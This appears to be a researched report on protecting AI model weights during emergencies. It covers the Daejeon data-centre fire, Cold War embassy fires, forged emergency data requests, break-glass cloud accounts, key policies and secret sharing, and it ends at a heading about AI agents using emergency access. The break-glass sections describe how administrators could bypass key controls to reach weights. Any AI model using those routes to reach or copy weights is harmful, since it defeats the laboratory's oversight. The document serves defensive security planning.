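The South Korean battery fire of 2025 broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs much of the government's computing. It started at about 8:20 p.m. on 26 September in a fifth-floor server room where 13 workers were replacing batteries, according to The Korea Times (2025). About 100 people evacuated. The Asia Business Daily's *Occurred While Power Was Being Cut Off for Battery Replacement* reports that around 170 fire personnel and 63 vehicles responded, and that bringing the main fire under control took nine hours and 50 minutes. The newspaper later reported that the fire was completely out after about 22 hours. By comparison, a fire at a Seoul data centre in September 2026 brought 80 firefighters and lasted just over three hours, according to ServerNews' *В Южной Корее опять загорелся ЦОД и опять из-за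 систем электропитания* (2026).

The operator, rather than the fire service, seems to have shut down most of the computers. The fire had disrupted the air conditioning, and officials feared that the servers would overheat. The Asia Business Daily's *Proactive Shutdown to Safeguard Information Systems* reports that 647 systems went down. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a paper by South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), puts the final count at 709. Staff restored 693 of them in Daejeon by mid-November and re-established others at a centre in Daegu by the end of December.

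All 384 burned batteries were out of the building by the next afternoon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. Police brought in 20 forensic investigators, and BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reports that the six batteries suspected of starting the fire went to the National Forensic Service. Batteries store no data, but investigators would have had the same reason to take away a server if they had suspected one of starting the fire.

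Fire inspectors had found the building much harder to enter. The Asia Business Daily's *National Information Resources Daejeon Center Unable to Conduct Fire Safety Inspection* reports that in 2024 they saw only the first floor, because the floors above were a secure area and the two sides could not agree on access. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that state auditors found an official had turned down another inspection for the same reason five months before the fire. Yet the same agency's centres in Gwangju, Daegu and Gongju had let inspectors onto every floor, so evidently the Daejeon centre could have been inspected without giving up secrecy.

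The refused inspections slowed the fire service. A member of parliament, Kim Seonghoe, told a hearing that crews learned only 54 minutes after dispatch that batteries and servers shared a room. The Asia Business Daily's *Acting Fire Agency Chief* (2025) also reports that firefighters had trouble obtaining the building's blueprints. The refused inspections may not explain all of the delay. The fire service's advance report on the site left out lithium batteries, and South Korean law did not class them as a hazardous material, so an inspector might have seen them and still not listed them. The acting head of the fire agency conceded that the reports had not been thorough enough.

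The centre also asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment, so they relied on carbon dioxide and used very little water, which slowed them down. Dawn's *South Korea scrambles to restore services after major state data centre fire* reports that heat from the batteries also held them back. The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, almost six times the centre's own estimate. A laboratory might similarly want to protect its machines, but it has much less reason to if it keeps an encrypted copy of the weights at another site. Firefighters can then use as much water as they need.

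### Site plans made in advance

Fire services try to avoid surprises like those in Daejeon with a pre-incident plan, a short file on one building that crews can read on the way there. It typically covers the entrances, stairs, water supply, hazardous materials, power switches and people to call. Firefighters write it with the owner, usually after walking through the site, and update it when the building changes.

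The plan is also sensitive, because it describes the inside of a secure building to people who don't work there. It can leave out which racks hold model weights, but firefighters have to know which rooms contain batteries or a gas system that could suffocate them. Risk Logic recommends a tested plan for isolating power, so that responders can quickly cut power to burning equipment and leave unaffected back-up systems running. In Hillsboro, that might have shortened the wait beside a live cabinet. It would also help keep cameras and locks working elsewhere in the building.

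Some fire departments start preparing before a data centre opens. *Data centers are booming*, from the North American firefighters' union IAFF, describes how the department in Red Oak, Texas, named a point person while Google and two other companies were still building there. *소방청, 전국 데이터센터 163곳 화재안전조사…배터리·전기설비 집중 점검* (김, 2026) reports that South Korea's fire agency planned to inspect 163 public and private data centres from September 2026, focusing on batteries and electrical equipment. On 3 December, a South Korean government committee approved mandatory safety procedures for installing, replacing or moving major equipment, according to Telecompaper's *Korea tightens data centre safety requirements following battery fire* (2026).

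In a survey covered by FireRescue1's *Report examines how fire chiefs are preparing for data center emergencies* (2026), 68 per cent of American fire chiefs expected data centres to change their departments' planning. The survey came from the innovation arm of the Center for Public Safety Excellence, which accredits fire departments. FireRescue1 explains that these surveys go to accredited departments and to chiefs who hold the organisation's professional credential. Accredited departments have chosen to undergo outside assessment and probably plan more than most, so the result may not hold for a small rural department with a new AI site in its district. The survey also measured only expectations, and a chief who expects planning to change may not yet have a key, a floor plan or a contact at the local data centre.

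### Medical emergencies

When someone collapses in a server hall, the other doors stay locked, the guards stay at their posts and most employees keep working. An ambulance usually brings two people, and in many US cities a fire engine brings three or four more. They all need to reach one spot and then leave with the patient.

A cardiac arrest requires an even faster response than most fires. By a common estimate, the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 per cent with every minute without chest compressions and a defibrillator. An ambulance may not get across a guarded campus in time, so people already inside have to give the first help. Every shift therefore needs trained first aiders who can enter the restricted rooms, and a defibrillator near those rooms. A ban on working alone also helps, because someone will see the collapse and call for help.

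Ambulance crews in England have no general legal power to break in. They call the police, who may force entry to save life or limb. A staffed data centre should never need forced entry, because one employee can meet the ambulance at the gate and walk the crew through each door while another stays with the patient. The air is safe to breathe, so the escort can stay in the room the whole time. This makes a medical call much easier to secure than a fire, even if a crew member is an impostor.

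Some security rules still need exceptions in an emergency. A ban on electronic devices near the machines cannot apply to paramedics' heart monitors, even though these store data and many can send it over a mobile network. Nobody should delay a stretcher to search it. The patient's bag and laptop can follow later, after the usual checks.

On a medical call, rescuers cannot safely touch a person who has had an electric shock until someone has cut the power to the equipment involved. If fire-suppression gas has filled the room, only firefighters with breathing apparatus can go in, and the escort has to wait outside.

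## Have thieves used real or pretended emergencies before?

Thieves have used both real and pretended emergencies, though no publicly known case involves model weights. People who came in with the Soviet fire brigade took papers and computer disks from the burning US embassy in Moscow. Criminals have obtained customer data from technology companies by claiming that somebody's life was in danger. Robbers dressed as police once talked their way into a London data centre.

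The Moscow embassy fires are the cases most like a fire at an AI laboratory, because an organisation with secrets had to let strangers into rooms it normally kept closed to them. The embassy occupied a ten-storey former apartment building, with its most secret work on the top floors, and had serious fires in 1977, 1988 and 1991. Its staff did not always handle the firefighters the same way, so the fires allow some comparison.

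### Moscow, 1977: entry refused, then allowed

The 1977 fire broke out on the embassy's eighth floor on the evening of Friday 26 August. ADST (2014), a US association that collects diplomats' recollections, published witness accounts by William Brown, the embassy's political counsellor, and James Schumaker, a young officer who had arrived a few weeks earlier. When Schumaker reached the embassy, most of the eighth floor was alight and no fire engines had arrived. About a dozen Marines and navy construction workers had tried and failed to put the fire out, according to *Devastating blaze sweeps through Moscow embassy*, a report by the news agency NZPA from the following Monday.

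The ambassador, Malcolm Toon, took charge from the pavement. He let the Soviet crews work on some floors, with Americans watching them, but kept them off the tenth, which held the defence attachés' offices and some of the most sensitive equipment. When the brigade commander asked to go up to the attic, Toon answered, "Let it burn." He gave way after a senior Soviet fire official, who had repeatedly pressed for more access, warned that the Americans might lose the whole building.

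The witnesses disagree about who was left to watch the firefighters after that. Brown recalls Toon ordering out the last of the Marines and knows of only two Americans who disobeyed orders and stayed, the CIA's station chief and a sergeant from the defence attaché's office. They were destroying secret material. Schumaker says several military officers escorted the firefighters on the tenth floor to keep the KGB, the Soviet security service, away from the safes, while another diplomat watched the ninth. Schumaker's version is easier to believe on this point because Brown was outside for most of the night and admits not knowing at the time that anyone had stayed. But Schumaker was also outside and relies partly on what colleagues said later.

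They also remember the firefighters differently. Brown saw men in brand-new uniforms racing up the ladders and took them for intelligence specialists. Schumaker describes the first crews as poorly trained young men with old equipment and leaking hoses, but says they fought the fire well. After reading other eyewitness accounts, he thinks it unlikely that any of the first crews were KGB officers but has little doubt that some later arrivals were.

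It is even less certain what they took. Toon told reporters that weekend that staff had left some files open in the rush but had locked most in fire-resistant safes. He conceded that Soviet personnel might have got in without an American present, but said he knew of no compromise. Brown, interviewed in 1998, recalled obvious signs that people had searched the rubble and opened safes, and spoke of "major losses of classified materials". In a Washington Times article, *Soviets regularly foil U.S. security efforts*, Gertz (1987) cited unnamed sources who said that KGB agents had reached the embassy's communications equipment and who believed that the KGB had intercepted the replacement equipment the next day.

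Toon spoke while the ruins were still smouldering and had good reason to sound reassuring. Brown had more time to learn what was missing, but was recalling events from 21 years earlier. Someone probably did go through the safes. Brown's account leaves open whether the intruders broke into locked safes or found them open. The difference matters to a laboratory because only a forced safe would be evidence that locks failed.

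There is no good evidence that the KGB started the fire. Toon blamed an electrical fault and dismissed arson, while Schumaker thinks the most likely cause was a hot-water kettle left on in the economic section. The KGB could wait for an accident because the Soviet state already controlled the people who would respond to it.

### What refusing entry cost

The fire burned for more than nine hours, and half the roof collapsed shortly before dawn. It gutted the eighth floor and part of the ninth, and Toon estimated that only 30 per cent of the offices would be usable straight away. Repairs took about five months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *150 Forced to Flee Blaze at U.S. Embassy in Moscow*, US officials later said the damage was particularly severe because Toon had kept firefighters out of the communications centre and other sensitive areas. The refusal can't explain all the damage,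 since the fire had already taken hold on the eighth floor before the first crew arrived.

Nobody died, but some of the people guarding secrets suffered from the smoke. The station chief stood over the CIA's files with a revolver and refused a direct order to leave, even if the building burned down. According to a telephone technician, Jack Matlock, then the deputy head of the embassy, stayed so long trying to save books that the technician had to carry him out. A communications officer on the ninth floor did not hear the alarm and was nearly trapped until Marines broke in to check the room.

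Soviet diplomats behaved much as Toon did when their buildings in Canada caught fire. On New Year's Day 1956, an electrical fault started a fire in the communications room of the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. According to the Historical Society of Ottawa's *The Soviet Embassy Fire*, staff fought it with extinguishers and a small hose for half an hour before anyone raised the alarm. Firefighters arrived within ten minutes of the call, but embassy staff claimed diplomatic immunity and blocked them, and one official struck the fire chief. Diplomats kept going back inside for filing cabinets and a heavy piece of radio equipment. The crews had to fight the fire from outside, and the building was a total loss.

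In 1987, staff at the Soviet consulate in Montreal tried to put out a small basement fire with garden hoses and snow. Neighbours called the fire department, but consular officials kept the crews at the door for 15 minutes to protect documents. The Historical Society blames the delay for turning a minor fire into a major one.

In both Canadian cases the staff also failed to call for help promptly, so it is hard to separate the harm done by the late call from the harm done by the locked door. A laboratory should avoid both. It also has no diplomatic immunity, so firefighters in England or the United States could break in.

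### Moscow, 1988 and 1991: escorts

In 1988 a fire started in an empty fifth-floor room that was under renovation at the US embassy in Moscow. About 150 people went out into a snowstorm, and Marines escorted Soviet firefighters into the compound. The escort arrangement seems to have gone smoothly, but it was an easy test because the fire stayed in an unclassified area, and the embassy's main working floors began one storey up.

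The fire on 28 March 1991 was much harder to manage. Sparks from a welder's torch apparently started it, and it climbed a lift shaft to the roof. This time officials called the fire brigade immediately, and Marines led the crews through the building. At the fire's height, 180 firefighters were at the scene. An embassy spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that it would have been "unconscionable" to risk several hundred lives by not calling for help (*Fire Puts U.S. Moscow Embassy Out of Business*).

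The escort lasted about half an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Firefighters Stole U.S. Documents at Embassy* reports that, according to the State Department, it ended because the Marines' respirators ran out and the heat and smoke threatened their lives. Soviet firefighters then moved freely through the embassy for about two hours, during the worst of the fire. Somebody took papers, some of them classified, and computer disks from offices that staff had left open. The department's preliminary finding was that the most sensitive areas had been properly locked and not broken into. It found no evidence that coding or secure communications equipment was missing.

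The Los Angeles Times' *KGB Snooped During Embassy Fire, U.S. Says* cites a less reassuring report in the Washington Times that four KGB officers in protective suits posed as firefighters and carried out secure telephones, communications equipment and passports. The theft of secure telephones would be hard to reconcile with the State Department's finding. The department had an interest in playing down the loss, but it admitted the thefts and protested about them to the Soviet foreign ministry. Its account of what happened behind the locked doors is better supported, though it was an early assessment by the organisation that had lost the papers.

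The exit check also failed. Lawson, who ran the embassy's communications unit, writes that security staff spotted three suspected KGB "firemen" leaving the building. The three evaded a checkpoint and left in a taxi waiting round the corner.

The real firefighters took serious risks. Smoke overcame several of them, and the State Department praised their courage while complaining about the thefts. Guards who suspected everyone dressed as a firefighter would have obstructed the people saving the building and still had no reliable way to identify the spies.

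### Who locked the doors

The locks seem to have protected the embassy better than the escorts did, but locking up papers put people in danger. When the alarm sounded, Lawson assumed it was false, because construction work often set it off, and went to reset it. Many colleagues went outside thinking it was another drill. Once the danger was clear, staff spent part of a 15-minute evacuation pushing secret papers into safes, and some had to leave before finishing.

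Lawson and a colleague, Donna Chick-Bowers, stayed after everyone else had left to secure the communications vault, notify Washington and collect the safe combinations and emergency encryption keys. When they opened the doors to leave, thick smoke surrounded them. They felt their way down several flights of stairs to an emergency exit, found flames on the other side, and had to climb back up two flights to reach the front entrance. Members of the team later went back into the burning building more than once to fetch equipment that the embassy needed to contact Washington.

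A laboratory can avoid asking this of its staff by using a self-closing server-hall door that locks behind the last person out and a key management system that leaves no encryption keys to collect by hand. The State Department also decided not to discipline employees who had left safes open, because the fire had made it impossible for everyone to lock up. That was sensible, since employees who expect punishment for an unlocked safe may stay in the smoke to lock it.

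Brown drew similar conclusions from the 1977 fire. In later postings as ambassador, Brown limited more tightly how much paper the embassy held and wanted emergency communications equipment stored at a separate site. Brown also thought Toon should not have stood at the kerb, where the Soviet fire official could keep applying pressure in person. The first two lessons apply easily to a laboratory, which can keep fewer readable copies of its weights and a secure back-up elsewhere. The third is less useful because a laboratory cannot keep firefighters out anyway.

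The 1977 and 1991 embassy fires are a poor test of whether refusing entry to firefighters increases the damage, because they started in different places and spread in different ways. The day after the 1991 fire, the Los Angeles Times wrote that the earlier one had done even greater damage, after officials refused for a time to let firefighters in. But prompt entry did not save the roof in 1991 either, and an embassy spokesman expected to be out of the building indefinitely. The fires offer better evidence about theft than about firefighting, though that evidence comes from only one building during the Cold War.

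### Fake emergency data requests

Thieves can fake an emergency instead of waiting for a real one, and the best-documented examples involve customer data held by technology companies. Police who want such data normally need a court order or similar legal document, which takes time, but the law makes an exception for emergencies such as kidnappings. Under the U.S. Code (2010), a company may give the contents of messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it to do so without delay. A matching exception covers customer records. Police call a request made under these exceptions an emergency data request. The exceptions allow companies to hand over data but do not require them to.

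Companies agree to most of these emergency requests. Apple received 1,162 in the second half of 2020 and provided data in response to 93 per cent, while Meta received 21,700 in the first half of 2021 and provided some data for 77 per cent. These figures come from *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the South China Morning Post. They cover every emergency request the two companies received, and nobody has published how many were forged.

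In mid-2021 both companies gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses to hackers who had forged such requests. The investigators' sources believed that the hackers had sent them from hijacked police email accounts, and suspected that some of the hackers were minors. Discord, a chat platform, was also deceived. Its staff confirmed that the request came from a genuine police account, but a criminal was using the account. SoyaCincau, citing another Bloomberg report, says that Google, Snap and Twitter also handed over data. The criminals used the data to harass, blackmail and sexually extort people, including children.

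Some impostors have needed much less preparation. 404 Media reports that Verizon gave a victim's address and phone logs to an alleged stalker who posed as a police officer and wrote from a ProtonMail account, which anyone can open. The alleged stalker then drove, armed with a knife, to where the victim was thought to live.

In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that fraudulent emergency data requests were becoming more common. Its notice, *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests*, describes criminals advertising stolen government email accounts and offering lessons in forging requests. In one type of message, criminals claimed that someone would suffer greatly or die unless the company replied immediately. PayPal refused a request that cited a child-trafficking investigation and included a case number, so a company can catch a forgery even when the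 story is distressing and the paperwork looks complete.

The FBI advises staff to look for altered signatures and logos, and to check that the laws cited belong to the country the request supposedly comes from. If they are still suspicious, they should contact both the sender and the authority behind the request. Contacting the authority matters more, because a reply to a hijacked account reaches the criminal. Staff therefore need to ring the police agency on a number they have found independently. The FBI also encourages companies to get to know their local field office in advance, just as a data centre should get to know its fire service before a fire.

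Some companies have moved requests from email to online portals that only approved agencies may use, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In September 2025 Google confirmed that criminals had created a fraudulent account on its portal. Google shut the account down (Paganini, 2025, *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)*), and TechRadar's *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive law enforcement portal* reports that the criminals did not reach any user data.

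The older method still worked a year later, when the financial company Revolut answered fraudulent emergency requests sent from a real government email address, as Martin (2026) reports in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*. According to notices that customers shared, the exposed data included copies of passports, bank statements and transaction histories. Revolut said only a limited number of customers were affected. Many of those targeted appear to have been wealthy people in the cryptocurrency business, so the criminals probably chose their victims carefully.

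This exception covers customers' messages and records, so nobody could use it to obtain weights, but the cases show how identity checks can fail under pressure. Discord and Revolut each dealt with a genuine police account, but that did not prove that a police officer was using it. Similarly, a uniform or badge at the door of a data centre does not prove that the person wearing it is entitled to it. Callers who pretend to be locked-out employees exploit the same weakness at company help desks.

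Closing the exception would be a mistake. Allison Nixon of the security firm Unit 221B told Bloomberg that each failure involved "a person trying to do the right thing", and that quick responses by such teams had often saved lives. A company can usually spare a few minutes for a phone call before it releases data, but a guard facing a fire crew can't wait and has to open the door while a colleague makes the call.

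### The London robbery

At about 9 pm on 6 December 2007, between three and five men dressed as police officers arrived at a Verizon Business data centre in King's Cross, London. The Register's *Police launch hunt for bogus bobbies* (2007), which draws on details from the Metropolitan Police, reports that the men claimed to be investigating people on the roof. Once inside, they tied up the five staff and stole computer hardware. Real police officers were called just after 10 pm. One employee needed treatment for shock, but nobody was otherwise hurt.

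The police said the haul included motherboards, the main circuit boards of computers, which do not normally store customers' data. An earlier report, The Register's *Data centre looted in multimillion pound overnight heist* (2007), said the robbers were not thought to have taken any data. Catchpole's *Thieves strike London data centre* values the hardware at around £2 million. Accounts differ on small points, such as whether the robbers used handcuffs, but agree on the disguise and the pretext.

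The men used an urgent police matter as their pretext, rather than a fire or a collapse. Their disguise got them through the door, and after that they relied on force. If staff had called the police control room before letting them in, they might have exposed the story. They had time to call, because a report of people on a roof is less pressing than smoke in a corridor.

These robbers seem to have wanted equipment to sell. The thieves who raided Vodafone and O2 sites in later cases, described in Information Age's *Criminal intent*, may have wanted the same. A detective called the Vodafone raid a targeted attack, and the raiders apparently knew what was inside an unmarked building. Such thieves might steal a drive without knowing that it held model weights, and could then sell it to someone who knew what was on it.

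### Would it work against a laboratory?

The Moscow intruders could read stolen papers immediately. A laboratory that encrypts its stored weights and keeps the keys elsewhere is better protected than the embassy was, unless staff leave readable copies on laptops or desks. Those copies are the closest equivalent to the disks in the embassy's open offices.

A thief would also have to find the right drive. A White House official suggested in 1991 that intruders who did not know the embassy's layout would have struggled to find the most sensitive material during a fire, though they might have come across a desk with secret cables. Rows of similar servers would presumably be at least as confusing, so an insider, or an outsider with an insider's help, would have a better chance than a stranger in a borrowed uniform.

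The biggest difference is who sends the firefighters. In Moscow, the state that most wanted to read the embassy's papers also ran the fire brigade, and could add its own officers to the crews. A foreign intelligence service that wanted weights from a data centre in Oregon would have to recruit a local firefighter in advance or send impostors who could blend in with a real crew. Both are much harder, and there is no public record of anyone trying either at an AI laboratory.

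The comparison is closer when a developer keeps its weights abroad. The host country then supplies the firefighters, police and ambulance crews, and its officials may control the building for hours, as officials in the Emirates controlled the power at Amazon's site there. A developer choosing a location should therefore consider both the quality of the country's fire service and whether its government might want the weights.

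No case involving weights is known, but one may still have happened, since even the theft of papers and disks can take time to come out. After the 1991 fire, the State Department first said that security did not seem to have been compromised. The White House acknowledged the unescorted access only later, on the day a newspaper revealed it.

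## How does emergency access to computer systems work?

Engineers can repair most of a data centre's computers remotely, so guards and locked doors do little to limit what someone can do with an emergency login. Large organisations need such logins because they usually rely on single sign-on, where staff log in once with an identity provider to use many systems. If the provider fails, the engineers who would repair it may be locked out too. *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes this as a circular dependency.

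An expired certificate or a deleted setting can lock administrators out just as a crash of the identity provider can. So can a failure of the second factor, the code or physical key that a user presents as well as a password. Microsoft gives the example of a mobile network failure that stops administrators from receiving their codes. Approval rules can also cause a lockout. If all the possible approvers need approval themselves before using their powers, nobody can approve anything.

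Break-glass access is a way around these failures. The name comes from the glass that people break to reach a fire alarm.

### The life of a break-glass account

A break-glass account must not depend on any system whose failure it is meant to work around. Microsoft recommends at least two accounts that exist only in its cloud and do not use an outside identity provider. Google Cloud recommends two to five, exempt from single sign-on and from the process that adds and removes accounts as staff come and go. Engineers should create the accounts and their permissions in advance, because the service that creates permissions may also be down in an emergency.

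Some fallbacks still depend on other systems. AWS offers one for when its own sign-on service fails, but it works only if the customer's outside identity provider is running. The engineer also needs a network route to the broken machine, which AWS calls the most commonly missed prerequisite. A laboratory that keeps its weights on an isolated network would need a workstation ready on that network.

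The login details have to be kept somewhere safe but reachable. Microsoft recommends fireproof safes in separate places. Google Cloud advises against software password managers and prefers to keep the password and the physical key apart, with copies in several offices. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* accepts a software vault for a shared account's password, partly because the vault's log shows who retrieved the password. But if staff open the vault through single sign-on, they can't get into it when single sign-on fails. A single safe beside the server hall would also be out of reach during an evacuation.

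AWS also recommends writing down in advance what counts as an emergency and how to confirm one. For example, administrators might have to check the main identity provider and its standby, and declare an emergency only if both are down. Each kind of failure should have its own procedure, because people tend to overuse a general one. A colleague or manager approves the request, with a backup approver if that person is unavailable. These checks take a few minutes but make it harder to fake an emergency.

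Any use of the account should set off an alert. Microsoft's sample rule sends an alert of the highest severity after a single login. Google's sample rule also covers failed logins and password changes, but it uses an hourly threshold and sends an email. A thief with a fast connection could copy the weights in less than an hour, so a laboratory should not wait for an hourly check or for someone to read an email. AWS recommends notifying the on-call staff directly and investigating any use that does not match a recorded emergency.

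A time limit normally applies to the session rather than the account. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency that many high-security organisations follow, distinguishes "emergency accounts" from "accounts of last resort". Staff create emergency accounts quickly during a crisis, and these should switch off automatically after a set period. Accounts of last resort stay available indefinitely, and a break-glass account prepared in advance belongs in this second group. In AWS's template, the account remains but each session lasts an hour by default, and the engineer must have used a second factor within the past hour.

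After someone uses emergency access, reviewers decide whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and compare what the engineer did with what the approver had authorised. To do this, they need to know who the engineer was. AWS's template records the engineer's username with every action in the session and prevents them from entering someone else's. Microsoft mainly recommends an account that belongs to no particular person, but offers individual accounts as an alternative that improves accountability. NIST lists shared accounts among the types that organisations may want to prohibit. Because a log entry for "emergency administrator" would not identify a thief, a laboratory has good reason to choose individual accounts for any system near its weights.

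Oracle recommends replacing the login details at least once a year and whenever a custodian changes jobs, and Microsoft recommends changing the safe's combination when someone with access leaves. It also makes sense to replace the login details after every real use, because more people may have seen the password. Google Cloud warns against automating password changes, because a tool that can change the most powerful passwords needs equally powerful rights and becomes a target itself.

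Finally, staff need to practise using emergency access. Microsoft sets a minimum of one drill every 90 days, and AWS recommends quarterly tests. AWS includes logins that should fail, such as those without a second factor or with one used too long ago. Without these tests, a team may find out months later that the system never required a second factor. A payment technology company ran such tests in more than 50 AWS accounts before a large migration, which it then completed without locking anyone out. However, AWS published that case, and one planned migration is weak evidence of how well these accounts work in a sudden outage.

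### Where the cloud providers differ

The four providers agree on separate accounts, alerts and regular tests. They differ more on the second authentication factor, how much power the account should have, and whether one person should be able to use it alone. AWS's *Break glass access* covers accounts for a whole organisation and describes a process that usually needs two people.

| Provider | Second factor | Administrator rights | Who holds the login details |
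|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A passkey or certificate, different from the administrators' everyday method | Permanent, at the highest level | Several authorised staff; no requirement for two people |
| Google Cloud | Physical security keys, at least two per account | Permanent, at the highest level | Authorised staff; password and key in different places |
| AWS | A physical device | Permanent accounts that take on temporary roles | Often one person with the password and another with the device |
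| Oracle | A physical key, or an app with a fingerprint or face check | Only what is needed to restore access | One person with the password and another with the device |

All four now expect a second factor, even in an emergency. Microsoft tells customers to exempt these accounts from rules that might block a login, such as a requirement to use an approved laptop. But Microsoft still requires more than one factor, so an emergency account with only a password is no longer good enough.

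Microsoft prefers passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic login stored on a device. Passkeys protect well against fake login pages, but they leave no password for a second person to hold. A laboratory that wants to require two people for access would need another method, such as keeping the device in a safe that takes two people to open.

The disagreement over administrator rights is harder to settle. Microsoft wants them to be permanent because a system that grants them on request may be part of what has failed. AWS adds that an engineer repairing a group of servers usually needs rights over the whole group, because the fault could be anywhere in it. A thief could do less damage with Oracle's narrower account, but an engineer might not be able to use it to repair an unexpected fault. A laboratory can use both approaches, with broad rights over the login system, which stores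 no weights, and narrow rights over the servers that run its models.

### Restarting a server without reading the weights

Permission to restore a service is separate from permission to read the weights, and an emergency seldom requires both. NIST's catalogue includes an "audited override", which lets people chosen by the organisation bypass access controls under conditions it sets, and records what they do. NIST suggests it for threats to human life or to an organisation's critical work. A laboratory could allow an override to restart servers, reroute traffic or repair the login system, but not to decrypt or copy a model.

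Suppose the weights are in an encrypted file and the key is in a key management system. The laboratory gives the server permission to request decryption, but gives no human account that permission. An emergency administrator can then restore the service without handling the key. When the administrator restarts the server, it identifies itself to the key management system and loads the weights.

In Amazon's key service, each key has a key policy, a list of rules about who may do what with it. According to AWS's *Key policies in Amazon KMS*, nobody has automatic rights over a key, not even its creator or the root user (the login with full control of an account). The default policy includes key administrators, who can manage a key but can't decrypt anything with it. AWS also describes customers who put one team in charge of stored files and another in charge of keys, so that neither team can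 both copy a file and read it.

However, AWS warns that key administrators can bypass this separation by changing the key policy to give themselves the permissions it withholds. An emergency account that can edit the policy can therefore give itself permission to decrypt the weights. The policy change would leave a record, but an alert helps only if someone can respond before the weights have been copied.

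People who can't edit the key policy may still be able to gain access to the key. AWS's *Examining the key policy* explains that the default policy lets an account's administrators grant access through the general permission system. Customers can prevent this by adding a condition that AWS publishes. The condition leaves the root user with full control of the key, so a laboratory that adopts it should not use that root login for break-glass access.

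Organisation-wide limits do not fully protect model weights from people with emergency ("break-glass") access. An AWS customer can set limits across its accounts, for example to forbid anyone from decrypting the weights, but these do not apply to the management account, where AWS recommends putting break-glass users. AWS also wants these users' emergency roles to be able to bypass such limits, because a badly written limit may be the fault that needs repairing. This is sensible for an ordinary company, but a laboratory would do better to keep the keys to its weights in a system that its break-glass users do not control.

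An administrator may also reach the weights through the server, even without rights over the key. Someone with full control of a group of servers can usually run a program under the same identity as the model, and the key system would treat that program as legitimate. AWS offers narrower rights that cover only part of a group, which would let an engineer repair the surrounding services without touching the model. Confidential computing can partly block this route, depending on the hardware. Google is trying to reduce people's privileges through automation, using what it calls Zero Touch interfaces. An engineer in a laboratory might similarly be able to request a restart but not log in to the server.

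The most important safeguard is to require two people for any change to the key policy. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes two-person approval for operations on the most sensitive models and their keys. When an operation involves weights, at least one approver must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The draft standard calls for technical enforcement, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. Its access-control section has no audited override, but later versions may add one because this draft covers only measures that take years to prepare.

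NIST cautions that waiting for a second person can be dangerous when public safety requires an immediate response. That concern applies much less to decrypting weights, where a delay normally only prolongs an outage.

### Splitting a key among several people

A laboratory needs a way to recover its weights if the key management system is destroyed. Secret sharing splits the key among several people so that any large enough group of them can rebuild it. This avoids giving a spare key to one person, who would be an obvious target and might be unreachable. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the best-known method in 1979.

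Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola. To require *k* holders, a computer treats the key as a number *S* and chooses a random polynomial that equals *S* at zero:

f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here *p* is a prime number larger than any possible key, and "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. The computer picks the coefficients *a* at random, gives f(1) to the first holder, f(2) to the second and so on, and then erases the polynomial.

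Suppose five people hold shares of a key, any three of them can rebuild it, the key is 7 and the prime is 17. If the computer picks f(x) = 7 + x + 3x², the five shares are 11, 4, 3, 8 and 2. When the first three holders meet, they can calculate the polynomial's value at zero with a standard formula, which for their positions is 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). Their shares give 33 − 12 + 3 = 24, and the remainder after dividing by 17 is 7, the original key.

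Two holders who combine their shares learn nothing about the key. For every possible key from 0 to 16, exactly one polynomial of this form passes through their two points, so all 17 keys remain equally likely and extra computing power doesn't help. Real keys are far longer, but each share is only about as long as the key and fits easily on a smart card, however large the model is.

The number of holders to require depends on whether the laboratory worries more about losing the key or having it stolen. Suppose each of five holders is reachable in an emergency with probability 0.8, and a thief has obtained any given holder's share with probability 0.05. If these events are independent, the chance that at least *k* of *n* holders are reachable is the sum of C(n, i) × 0.8ⁱ × 0.2ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. Replacing 0.8 with 0.05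 and 0.2 with 0.95 gives the chance that a thief has at least *k* shares.

| Scheme | Key available | Key exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Any 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| Any 3 of 7 | 99.5% | 0.38% |

Requiring three of five holders instead of two makes exposure about 20 times less likely, but the key is then unavailable in roughly one emergency in 17, compared with one in 149. For frontier weights, three of five is usually the better choice, because a laboratory with an encrypted copy elsewhere can wait a few hours for another holder but can't recall a stolen model. Requiring any three of seven is better than any two of five on both measures, though the laboratory then has to vet and train two more people.

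These percentages assume that holders fail independently, which isn't true in a disaster. Suppose three of the five holders work in the same building, and a fire forces them out without their shares. With only two shares left, a scheme that needs three can't work, and one that needs two works only if both remaining holders are reachable, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. An earthquake or a regional phone failure could also make holders in different buildings unreachable at the same time. Microsoft advises that an emergency device should have two network routes without a common point of failure, and the same principle applies to the people who hold the shares.

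Thefts can also be correlated. If three holders keep their shares in the same software vault, and a thief has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into it, the chance of exposure in the three-of-five scheme is at least 5 per cent rather than 0.12 per cent. The holders should therefore live in different places and store their shares in different ways. They should not all report to the same manager, who could pressure three of them at once.

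Once the holders combine their shares, the whole key exists on one machine, and whoever controls that machine could copy it. The holders should combine them only inside trusted hardware, and replace the key and all the shares afterwards. Because RAND's SL5 benchmark allows no back-up route to the keys, a laboratory aiming for that level would have to require approval from several holders in its normal procedure.

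### Can an AI agent use emergency access?
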